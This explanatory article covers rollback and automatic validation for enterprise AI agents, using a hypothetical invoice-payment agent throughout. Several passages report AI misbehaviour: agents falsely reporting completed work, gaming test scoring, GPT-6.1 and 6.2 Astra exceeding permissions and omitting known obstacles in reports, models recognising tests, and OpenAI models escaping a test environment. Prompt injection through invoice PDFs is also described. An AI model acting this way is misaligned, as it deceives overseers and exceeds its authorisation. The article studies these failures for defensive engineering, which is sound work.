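# One-click rollback and automatic validation as controls for deploying AI agents in enterprises

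## What do rollback and automatic validation mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent with access to a company's accounting system can look up a supplier, enter an invoice and send the money. Companies that give agents this kind of access rely on two controls, automatic validation and rollback. Automatic validation means that a machine checks the agent, or what the agent does, without waiting for a person. Rollback means returning to an earlier state after something has gone wrong. Both terms come from software engineering, and both become ambiguous when applied to agents. For example, "one-click rollback" doesn't specify what is returned to its earlier state.

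### The invoice agent and its versions

Suppose a company's AI agent handles 1,000 supplier invoices an hour, or 10,000 in a ten-hour day, and can change supplier records and make payments. Real designs are similar. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists accounts-payable agents that read invoices from PDFs, validate them against purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates and execute payments. In our example, one agent does all of these tasks.

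The agent processes each invoice through tool calls, which are requests to another system to read or change something there. It calls one tool to read the PDF and others to fetch the supplier's record and the purchase order. If the amounts agree, it makes two more calls, first to enter the invoice in the ledger and then to instruct the bank to pay it. Only these two calls change anything, and only the bank instruction sends money out of the company.

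An agent version is everything that determines how the agent behaves: its model, prompts, tool definitions, permissions, knowledge sources and settings. Knowledge sources are easy to forget. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), a user asks an agent to validate a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent looks up the company's payment procedure, dated January 2024, finds the rules for invoices under $50,000 and proceeds on that basis. *TRACE* marks this lookup as the root cause of what went wrong. If the document changes, the agent may act differently even with the same model and prompt. The document is therefore part of the version, and a manager who approves an agent is approving one version of it.

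Rolling an agent back to an earlier version may not restore its earlier behaviour if its memory has changed since. Many agents keep notes from one run to the next, and these notes affect later behaviour even though they aren't part of any released version. Help Net Security's *Cohesity adds recovery capabilities for AI agents and the data they manage* (2026), an article about a backup vendor's product, lists memory among the components that determine an agent's behaviour, along with configuration, credentials, guardrails and workflows.

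### One faulty payment and three kinds of rollback

Suppose a new version of the invoice agent goes live at 10:00 a.m. Somebody has reworded the prompt, and the agent now takes the bank account number from the invoice instead of the supplier record. At 10:05 an invoice arrives with a forged account number, and the agent pays €18,000 to a stranger. At 10:30 a clerk notices and clicks "roll back". By then the agent has handled about 500 invoices.

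If the button performs a **version rollback**, it puts an earlier version of the agent back into service. The old prompt returns, and the agent handles the next invoice correctly. The rollback doesn't recover the €18,000, which is already in someone's bank account, or identify which other payments were wrong. PCtipp's *Wenn KI-Agenten ausser Kontrolle geraten*, a Swiss magazine's article on a product from the recovery vendor Commvault, similarly says that restoring an agent's original configuration is not enough once the agent has changed several databases. Cohesity's product also has separate functions for the agent's memory and configuration and for the databases and files the agent works on. Both firms profit from stressing this gap, but the payment example shows it without relying on their claims.

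The button might instead perform a **run restore**, which returns one run of the agent to a checkpoint (a saved earlier point) and continues from there. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems that do this and found that they save quite different things. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the conversation, the intermediate results and the list of pending steps. After a restore, it reruns the steps that follow the checkpoint, including their tool calls. Cline, a coding agent, saves the project files and the matching point in the task history, and lets the user restore either one alone. E2B, which supplies isolated cloud environments for agents, saves the whole environment, including running programs.

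None of these checkpoints reaches the payment system. Wu and colleagues give a formal model of this. In simplified notation, if the checkpoint dates from time $c$ and the restore happens at a later time $r$, the agent resumes from the combination

$$(S_c,\; U,\; W_r)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the components that the checkpoint covers, and $U$ is the state of those it does not. $W$ is the state of the outside world, including banks, mailboxes and remote databases, at the time of the restore rather than the checkpoint. In the faulty payment example, the agent returns to its state before the payment, but the money has already gone. *ACRFence* (2026) identifies this as a case of the "output commit problem", long familiar in computer science, in which a system cannot take back output it has already released.

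Run restore is still useful within its scope. If an agent misreads a column after spending an hour reconciling a supplier's statement, it can go back a few steps instead of starting over. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that returns both the agent's context and its working environment to a checkpoint, and keeps a record of failed attempts so the agent can continue with what it learned from them.

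Only **action undo**, which means reversing changes an agent has already made in other systems, addresses the €18,000. Here it would start with asking the bank to recall the payment. Whether that works depends on the bank, the recipient and how much time has passed. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a product from Rubrik, another recovery vendor, that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases, configurations and code. Rubrik's general manager for AI, who has a commercial interest in promoting the product, told IT Brew that bank transfers, and actions outside the company's control generally, are harder to undo.

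Research has paid little attention to rollback for AI agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep state between sessions and found a rollback mechanism of any kind in 27. Those mechanisms include correcting an agent's stored facts, repairing half-finished workflows, and reversing outside effects such as payments, which Ding and colleagues judge to be even rarer. The survey covers a selected literature, so it is weak evidence of what vendors ship.

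### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

How far action undo can go depends on the action. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, give definitions that fit the invoice agent well. An action $a$ is *reversible* if some inverse action $a^{-1}$ exists such that doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ leaves the world exactly as it was. It is *compensatable* if no exact inverse exists but a further action brings about an acceptable state. It is *irreversible* if nothing can offset it, or only at a prohibitive cost. (Actions that merely read something form a class of their own and need no undoing.)

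Suppose an agent changes a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 60 by mistake. If the system has kept the old value and nobody has acted on the new one, restoring the old value reverses the change. If the agent pays an honest supplier twice, the supplier can refund the second payment or deduct it from the next bill. Both payments remain in the books, but the company recovers its money after some work and delay. If the agent emails one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor who reads them, the company can apologise and ask the competitor to delete the message, but it can't undo the disclosure.

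Exact reversal demands more than an undo command. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions:

- The system must have recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever performs the undo must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help.
- No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Under the third condition, many actions that look harmless can be reversed only for a limited time. A wrong account number in a supplier record is reversible until the agent next pays that supplier. If the agent processes 1,000 invoices an hour, that payment may come within minutes.

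The class of an action also depends on its circumstances, so the name of the tool ("send email", "make payment") isn't enough to classify it. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as irreversible and a sent email as compensatable, since one can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the message afterwards. Both classifications are reasonable for some emails. A correction repairs an email with the wrong meeting time but does nothing for a leaked price list. Similarly, an honest supplier can return a payment, but money sent to a fraudster who has emptied the account probably can't be recovered.

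Waghmare and Sufi nevertheless tried to label tools one by one, on a five-step scale that adds a class for actions with no effect and a class for those that are hard to recover from. They drafted labels for 536 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Of these, 333 change nothing. Of the 203 that change something, 115 got the label "irreversible" and only 31 got the label for exact restoration. These proportions are rough, because the scheme rates a tool by its broadest possible effect. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft labels. Of the 73 that differed, 67 were stricter, so by his judgment the draft is, if anything, too lenient.

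### Release checks, action checks and outcome checks

A machine can look for the €18,000 mistake at three moments.

A **release check** is an automatic test that an agent version must pass before it goes live. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build agents for business tasks, includes a very similar test. The finished agent receives 60 invoices, kept back for scoring, and must identify which ones a person should stop and review. For 80% of the score, the agent's output is compared with known answers to see whether it flagged the right invoices, what share of the faulty ones it caught, and whether it named the right fault. A language model determines the other 20% by grading the agent's stated reasons. A test set of this kind would have caught the reworded prompt only if the set included an invoice with a forged account number.

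An **action check** tests a single proposed action before it takes effect. For the invoice agent, it would be enough to refuse any payment order whose account number differs from the one in the supplier record. In *POLAR* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi describe a more ambitious check that searches for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed tool call, and rejects the call if its reversibility score is too low.

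An **outcome check** tests the state of a system after the agent has acted. It has to examine the system itself, because an agent's report of its own work is poor evidence. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) documents a run in which an agent working in business web applications noticed at step 124 that it had entered a wrong date. It tried to fix the date, assumed the fix had worked, and moved on. At step 210 it closed the task with a confident summary that listed a payment of $10,350 as recorded. An outcome check on the invoice agent would ignore such summaries and compare the bank statement with the supplier records.

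The value of each check depends on when it runs. The action check stops the €18,000 from leaving. The outcome check detects the loss afterwards, which helps only if action undo can still recover the money. Finding out an hour later does little harm when the duplicate payment went to an honest supplier. Once the price list has leaked, detection can only help prevent the next leak.

### Where the idea comes from

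Databases have long offered the cleanest form of rollback. A program groups several changes into a transaction, and the database can discard them all until the program commits them. A transfer between two accounts then happens completely or not at all. This works because every change is inside one database. For processes that run too long to keep a single transaction open, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987 to pair each step with a compensating action, such as a refund after a charge. *POLAR* traces recent recovery systems for agents back to that proposal.

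*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) first stated the idea for agents built on language models. At the time, people usually checked a model's proposed code or command before running it. *GoEx* pointed out that reading code and foreseeing its effects is hard, and argued that a person can often judge the result more easily than the proposal. It called checking the result "post-facto validation". Because the agent acts first, this is tolerable only if the person can undo the action or something limits the damage. For instance, an agent that may read email but not send it cannot write to the wrong recipient.

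The GoEx software paired actions with undo actions. For calls to web services, it looked up the reverse call in a table. If the table had none, GoEx had the language model write one and recorded whether it worked. For databases, the model could write a reversing command, which GoEx first tried out on a small mock database, or the real database could hold the transaction open until the user confirmed. The second option guaranteed the undo but slowed the database for other users.

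GoEx was a prototype and does not show current practice. To limit damage, it selected the credentials an agent could use partly by searching the user's request for the name of a service. The paper also reports no experiment on whether people find results easier to judge. Patil and colleagues conceded that their preference for judging results was somewhat philosophical. They compared a cake, which one tests by tasting, with an audit report, for which checking the process may be better. Invoice handling seems closer to the audit report, since a payment can look correct in the ledger even if nobody matched it to an order. They also gave an agent with access to a user's bank as an example of a risk users might refuse.

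GoEx relies on a person to validate results, but the invoice agent also produces them faster than one person can check. At one minute per invoice, checking a day's 10,000 results would take 167 hours, a full day's work for about 21 people. This is why people want to automate the checking.

GoEx used "undo" for action undo throughout. A product that advertises rollback today may offer any of the following.

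| Kind of rollback | What it restores | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Version rollback | The earlier prompts, model, permissions and other parts of the agent version | Payments, records and messages that the faulty version produced |
| Run restore | One run's saved state, in some systems with its files or running programs | The outside world, including money already sent; the agent version |
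| Action undo | Changes in other systems, as far as someone can erase or offset them | Irreversible effects; the faulty version, which can repeat the mistake |

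## What can be tested automatically before a new version of an agent goes live?

A release check runs before the agent touches real money, so a failure costs only time. Software teams usually arrange such tests in a pipeline, a fixed series of automated stages that every new version goes through in the same order. A failure at any stage stops the release. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists five stages for agents:

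1. Source: gather the code, prompts, configurations and evaluation datasets.
2. Build: package them and run ordinary software tests.
3. Evaluate: run the agent on test tasks and measure its behaviour.
4. Security scan: look for weaknesses to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and check the agent's permissions.
5. Deploy to production.

According to AWS, the evaluation stage is the one substantive addition to an ordinary software pipeline. In this stage, the team sets thresholds for how accurately the agent completes tasks, how often it makes things up and how often it picks the right tool. The pipeline blocks any version that misses a threshold. AWS warns that loose thresholds let faulty versions pass and tight ones block legitimate changes, and advises starting from the current version's scores and tightening from there. This is practical, but a threshold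 taken from the current version only tests whether the new one is about as good. If the current version of an invoice agent misses half of all forged invoices, a new version that also misses half will pass. AWS sells the services its guidance recommends and gives no figures on how many faulty versions such a pipeline stops.

AWS's source stage leaves out the agent's knowledge sources, so someone in accounting could edit the payment procedure without starting a pipeline. The company can avoid this by storing the procedure alongside the prompts, so that an edit triggers the tests.

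A new model calls for a full rerun of the tests, because a test result applies only to the model tested. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that repair computer infrastructure. Changing only the model inside the same agent software moved scores by more than 25 percentage points. The study excluded services that choose a model on the customer's behalf, because the choice can change without notice.

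### Tests of tools and permissions

The cheapest tests to run don't involve the language model. A tool definition describes what a tool does and what values it accepts, and a test program can check that the tool follows it. For example, the program can send a payment tool a valid order, one without an account number and one with a negative amount, and confirm that the tool accepts only the first. The program can also log in with the agent's own credentials and try actions the agent should never take, such as raising its payment limit or reading the payroll. The pipeline should stop if any of these attempts succeeds.

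Such tests give the same result every time, so running them once is enough. But they would have missed the problem with the reworded prompt that led the agent to send €18,000 to a stranger. The agent used the right tool, had permission to pay, and supplied a correctly formatted account number, but the number was wrong.

Testing whether the agent picks the right tool requires running the model. The test gives the agent a task and checks which tool it calls. For example, if one tool "updates" a supplier and another "registers" one, a vague tool description may lead the agent to register an existing supplier again, creating a duplicate record.

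### Replayed and simulated tasks

In a replay, the team stores past invoices along with everything the agent's tools returned at the time. The new version receives an invoice and its stored tool responses, and the test compares its payment order with the correct one without anything reaching a real system. OpenAI seems to do something related for its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

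Replaying past invoices would probably not have exposed the problem with the reworded prompt either. On a legitimate invoice, the printed account number matches the one in the supplier record, so the old and new versions produce identical payment orders, no matter how many such invoices are replayed.

Replay also stops working when the new version behaves differently for a good reason. If the new version looks up a contract that the old version never opened, the test has no stored response to return. It must then either fail the new version for being different or return a fabricated response.

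A simulation avoids this by giving the agent working copies of the systems it uses, which for the invoice agent would be the ledger, the supplier database and the bank. The agent can take any route, and the test scores the final state of those copies.

In InfraBench, Gao and colleagues gave agents 12 repair and deployment tasks on containers, virtual machines and physical servers. Each attempt started from a freshly built environment and typically lasted up to 30 minutes, without human help. The agents had full administrator rights but could not see the checking scripts. The researchers ran 18 combinations of agent software and model three times per task. Checks that the repair worked passed 91.5% of the time. Checks that it would last, for example through a restart, passed 80.9% of the time, and checks that the agent had cleaned up after itself passed only 38.9%. Not every task had all three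 kinds of check, so the three rates are not based on the same set of attempts. Still, checking only whether the service was running again would have missed most of the unfinished work.

An invoice agent could similarly pay the supplier the right amount but leave the purchase order open, so that a second invoice for the same goods would also match it. A simulated task should therefore check the ledger, the supplier record and the purchase order as well as the payment.

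Counting the tasks an agent marks as finished can overstate how many it has solved. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives results from 1,750 runs of four models on 50 coding tasks. One model submitted work in 100% of its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them, according to an external check.

### Why one pass is weak evidence

Language models usually vary their output from run to run, so an agent may pass a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday. Suppose the invoice agent handles a certain kind of invoice correctly 90% of the time, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds eight times in a row is

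$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

An agent that handles a certain kind of invoice correctly nine times out of ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test run. If a supplier sends such an invoice every week, there is a 57% chance that the agent gets at least one wrong within eight weeks.

How the team summarises repeated runs also matters. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each of three independent attempts has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once, but a 73% chance of succeeding all three times. The higher figure suits a coding assistant whose user can discard bad attempts. Only the lower figure is relevant for a payment agent, because it gets one attempt per invoice. Gao and colleagues report a best-of-three figure for their agents but caution that it doesn't estimate how reliable an agent would be without supervision.

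Averages can also mislead when they include partial credit. The highest mean score in InfraBench was 89.2%, but the strongest combination completed only 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. Partial credit is useful for measuring progress between models, but it makes little sense when an agent enters an invoice correctly and then pays the wrong account.

Running each task several times also shows whether failures are random or limited to certain tasks. An overall pass rate of 90% might mean that every invoice has a 10% chance of failure. Or it might mean that nine invoices in ten always pass and the tenth always fails, perhaps because it is in a foreign currency. The company can fix the second problem by sending foreign-currency invoices to a clerk, but it can't do this for random failures. Running each task once doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the pass rate is 90% in both.

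### How many runs does a release check need?

Suppose the invoice agent's true success rate is 92% and a rewritten version would reach 95%. At 10,000 invoices a day, that is the difference between 800 failures and 500. For a test with separate, independent runs of each version, the standard formula for the number of runs per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0736+0.0475)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

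The figure 1.96 keeps the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good versions at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The test needs the same number of runs to detect that the new version is worse, which is the purpose of a release check. With only 100 runs per version, the chance of detecting this difference falls to about 14%.

The team needs fewer invoices if it gives both versions the same ones and compares their results on each, as Jarmak recommends. Invoices that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. If the new version gets right 5% of the invoices that the old one got wrong, measured as a share of all invoices, and gets wrong 2% that the old one got right, about 610 invoices are enough to detect the improvement, each handled once by each version. The number of invoices saved depends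 on how often the versions disagree.

Rare but severe errors are harder to test for. Suppose the new version completes 300 test runs without paying the wrong account. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no error in 300 independent runs is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p \approx 0.01$. So 300 clean runs are compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 100 wrong payments a day. The table extends the calculation.

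| Test runs without a severe error | Error rate still possible (95% confidence) | Severe errors a day at 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower. The test simply can't show it.

Both calculations assume independent runs, and teams easily break this assumption. A team could run the 60 scoring invoices of *AppSci-Bench* five times each and call the result 300 runs. But if the agent handles each invoice the same way every time, the 300 runs contain no more information than 60, and the possible error rate rises to about 5%, or 500 errors a day. To learn how the agent will perform in use, the company needs many different invoices as well as many runs.

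A company that processes 10,000 invoices a day might be able to assemble even 30,000 varied test cases from past invoices. But someone must supply the right answer for each one, and the recorded payment may be wrong.

### Scoring by another model

A program can compare account numbers and amounts, but it can't easily judge whether the agent gave a sensible reason for holding an invoice, or whether its email to a supplier was accurate. Teams often use a second language model to make these judgments, as *AppSci-Bench* does for 20% of its score. The pipeline's reliability then depends on how well this model's grades agree with those of people who know the work.

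Simple agreement is a poor measure of this. Jarmak gives a constructed example of 100 items judged by two graders. Take one to be an accountant and the other a model. Both pass 85 items and both fail 5. The accountant alone fails another 5, and the model alone fails the remaining 5. They agree on 90% of the items. However, each of them passes 90% of the items overall, so they would agree $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only the agreement beyond chance, as a share of what was possible:

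$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.44, the model caught only five of the ten faulty items the accountant found. It agreed with the accountant on 90% of all items, but a grader that passed everything would have matched that rate without catching any faulty items.

Still, a grader like this may estimate the overall pass rate well. In the example, the model and the accountant both get 90% because the model happens to have as many false alarms as misses. The two may not be equal when it grades the agent's next version, which could make different mistakes.

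A company testing its grader also has to choose its sample carefully. In another of Jarmak's illustrations, 1,000 items from real use comprise 950 routine ones, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests instead taking 40 items of each kind and weighting the results back to their real proportions. With 40 defects, one miss changes the detection rate by only 2.5 points.

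Both arithmetic examples show how a claim of "90% agreement with experts" can be misleading, though they don't measure how good any particular grader is. Before relying on such a claim, a manager should ask how many faulty items the experts found and how many of those the grader caught.

Gao and colleagues used a model grader more cautiously. Their language model checked 16,511 commands that agents had run in InfraBench against a list of seven kinds of danger. It flagged 27, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the scoring system. They treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, and rely on direct checks of the system, such as whether the original data are intact, to establish that something went wrong. The same approach would suit invoices. The grader can pick out strange explanations for a person to read, but whether the version passes should depend on checks of the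 ledger and the pretend bank.

### When the test is wrong

An agent can also pass because the test is faulty. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test, but its program didn't store anything. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them whenever a test tried to read them.

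Krentsel and colleagues divide such failures into a requirement gap and a model gap. A requirement gap is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. Nobody had written that the database must store the values it receives, because it seemed too obvious. A model gap is a difference between the test environment and the real world, such as when values are predictable in the benchmark but arbitrary in real use. Closing one gap doesn't close the other. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that either gap is fully closed, even with a mathematical proof that the program meets its written requirements.

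The invoice agent's tests could easily have both gaps. "Pay the correct supplier" doesn't specify that the account number must come from the supplier record, and a simulated bank that accepts every order instantly lacks the rejections and delays of a real one. Krentsel and colleagues note that people may recognise the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. They recommend adding failures that occur in use to the tests, which for the invoice agent would mean adding the forged invoice to the test set the same day.

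Wrong answers in the test set can also make scores misleading. If 5% of the test invoices have an incorrect expected result, a perfect agent scores 95%, and a team with a 96% threshold would reject it. If two versions score 92% and 95%, the difference might come from labelling errors. Krentsel and colleagues cite audits that found leading benchmarks accepted wrong solutions because of vague task descriptions and flawed scoring programs. A company's private test set has usually had much less scrutiny than a public benchmark.

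Some agents exploit such faults far more readily than others. Gray Swan, a firm that sells AI security testing, measured how often models gamed the scoring in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A high test score from a model near the top of that range is hard to interpret. It helps to keep the checking scripts where the agent can't reach them, as InfraBench does, and to replace test invoices regularly.

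### Security tests

The invoice agent reads documents from strangers. An attacker can put a line in a PDF saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and telling the agent to update the record. To test for this, the team puts such lines in test invoices and checks whether the agent changes the supplier record.

Gray Swan also tested models against 15 attacks of this type. UA.News reports that the attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switched models to save money could therefore make a fairly resistant agent very vulnerable, even if the prompt stayed the same. One security score also can't stand in for another, since Google's models produced both the best figure on hidden instructions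 and the worst on gaming the scoring.

Even a 2.3% success rate is risky when attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with that probability, an attacker who sends 30 malicious invoices has about an even chance of getting at least one through, and the invoice agent handles 30 invoices in under two minutes. Gray Swan's figures come from its own scenarios, so the rate may be higher or lower for a particular agent and its tools. But even an agent that nearly always passes a security test still needs checks on individual payments.

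### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A release check led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle longer tasks in ChatGPT and Codex with less human help. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but said on 28 September that it would not. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

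OpenAI compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, much as a company would compare two versions of its invoice agent. Jain said the new model did worse in two safety evaluations, which the public accounts don't name, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model also gave up less often when a task became difficult. Persistence is useful, but it also makes an agent less likely to stop and ask. An invoice agent, for example, might work around a missing purchase order instead of reporting it.

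People looked at the test results and made a judgment. Jain spoke of a trade-off, and no published account describes a fixed threshold like those in AWS's pipeline. To act on the results, OpenAI had to give up a launch it had planned for the following month. Managers who may overrule a release check's report have to make the same kind of judgment.

The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. After OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra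 more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulation. The tests used different situations, so both results may well be correct, but the 0% clearly doesn't extend to every way a model can exceed its authorisation.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says OpenAI used the delay to establish stronger safeguards. The problem with reporting had not entirely gone away. OpenAI's safety report on the new models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Its summary, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its users and developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles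 when reporting their work. OpenAI evidently considered the result good enough to release, but a company that builds on the model may not. It would be wise to include in its tests some invoices that the agent cannot process and check whether the agent admits this.

The summary also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. This casts doubt on every result in this section that comes from artificial tasks, because a model that recognises a test might behave better there than in ordinary work. The commentary's prediction that future Astra models will always recognise tests is a guess, but the increase from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra supports the concern.

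### A trial beside the old version

A shadow trial on real work reduces this problem. The old version continues to handle every invoice while the new version receives a copy. The new version can read the supplier records and purchase orders, but its ledger entries and payment orders go into a log. The team then compares the log with what the old version did. AWS's five stages don't include such a trial, so a company would add it just before the deployment stage.

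The invoice agent suits this method well because it does nearly all of its work by reading and changes things only in its last two steps. If an agent writes early and then reads back what it wrote, the real systems won't contain its changes, so it needs a simulated copy of those systems for the rest of the task.

People can focus their review on the invoices where the old and new versions disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of 10,000 invoices a day, people have 200 to check, which takes a little over three hours at one minute each. This review misses invoices on which both versions make the same mistake, so the team should also check a random sample of the invoices where they agree.

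The permission test is critical here because if the shadow version still has working credentials for the bank, the company will pay every invoice twice. Read-only credentials prevent this more reliably than an instruction in the prompt not to pay.

Short trials can miss rare events. If an agent processes 10,000 invoices a day and one in 10,000 carries a forged account number, a one-day trial has a 37% chance of including no forgeries. The trial would then not show whether the reworded prompt catches them. A five-day trial would almost certainly include at least one, and the team can also add forgeries to the new version's copy of the invoices instead of waiting for real ones.

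AWS also recommends testing the pipeline itself before it goes into service, by triggering a rollback on purpose and confirming that the previous version comes back. Otherwise the team will first try a rollback during an incident, when a faulty agent may already be sending out payments.

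## How is a faulty version of an agent withdrawn?

A company withdraws a faulty agent version by rolling back to an earlier one. This requires a complete copy of the earlier version, and everything it depends on must still exist and behave as before. Someone also has to notice the fault, which can take much longer than the rollback.

### Storing versions

AWS's platform for running agents stores a new version each time a company updates its agent, and nobody can alter a stored version. According to AWS, each version contains the model, the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), tools, memory, limits and environment. Since these are configuration, "memory" presumably means the memory settings rather than the notes the agent has accumulated. Other software reaches the agent through an endpoint, an address that points to one version. To roll back, the company points the endpoint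 at an older version.

The platform's default endpoint moves to the newest version automatically. If the company sends its invoices there, every saved change immediately affects all 1,000 invoices an hour. A separate endpoint avoids this because it stays on one version until someone moves it.

Going back one version isn't always enough. Suppose someone releases a faulty prompt on Monday and an unrelated change on Tuesday. Going back one version then restores Monday's version, which still has the faulty prompt. AWS therefore advises companies to label the last version known to work well as the rollback target.

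### What can break a version rollback

DigitalOcean, another cloud provider, allows an agent to return to an earlier version only if that version's knowledge bases, guardrails and connections to functions and other agents are still available, according to *How to Rollback to a Previous Version of Agents*. The company also needs dated copies of the documents in the knowledge bases, because the restored version will follow whatever payment procedure is stored there now.

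Rollback on this platform takes two clicks. The first opens a comparison of the two versions' settings, and the second deploys the old version and archives the current one. The comparison is worth the extra click because it shows what else will change. Agents built with DigitalOcean's Agent Development Kit have no automated rollback, so the company has to redeploy the old code itself.

A company that rents its model from a provider can't store the model, so it can return to an old version only while the provider still offers it. OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that GPT-5 would stop accepting ordinary requests on 11 December. If a company moved its invoice agent from GPT-5 to a newer model in November, it could return to GPT-5 for only a few weeks. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. Anthropic's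 *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days for publicly released models, and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets a standard notice of 14 days, after which requests return an error. A company should test a second, current model as a fallback before the provider retires the old one.

Prompts can disappear in the same way. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move the prompts into their own code. A company that kept its only copies there would lose part of every old version of its agent.

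The systems around the agent change too. If the bank starts requiring a reference number with each payment order, a version from before the change will send orders that the bank rejects. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a database column that is deleted after a release. Switching back then fails because the old program still reads that column. The remedy is to add the new column first and keep both columns until nobody needs the old version.

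Memory written by the faulty version can also carry the fault into the restored one. Suppose the reworded prompt led the agent to pay a forged invoice and then note that the supplier had changed banks. Under the restored prompt, the agent should again use the account number in the supplier record, but it may read the note and conclude that the record is out of date. The company can prevent this by labelling each note with the version that wrote it and hiding the withdrawn version's notes. Returning the whole memory to an earlier checkpoint is simpler, but if both versions were running, it also discards useful notes from the good one.

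### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 after a faulty software release, and an attempt to withdraw the release made things worse. The software involved no AI, but a company could make the same mistake with an agent. The US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

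Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. For a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August, Knight wrote new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. The new code reused the flag (a yes/no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

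From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades.

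While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This version rollback restored the earlier program, but incoming orders still carried the flag, which made the earlier program run Power Peg. The seven servers then began malfunctioning in the same way as the eighth.

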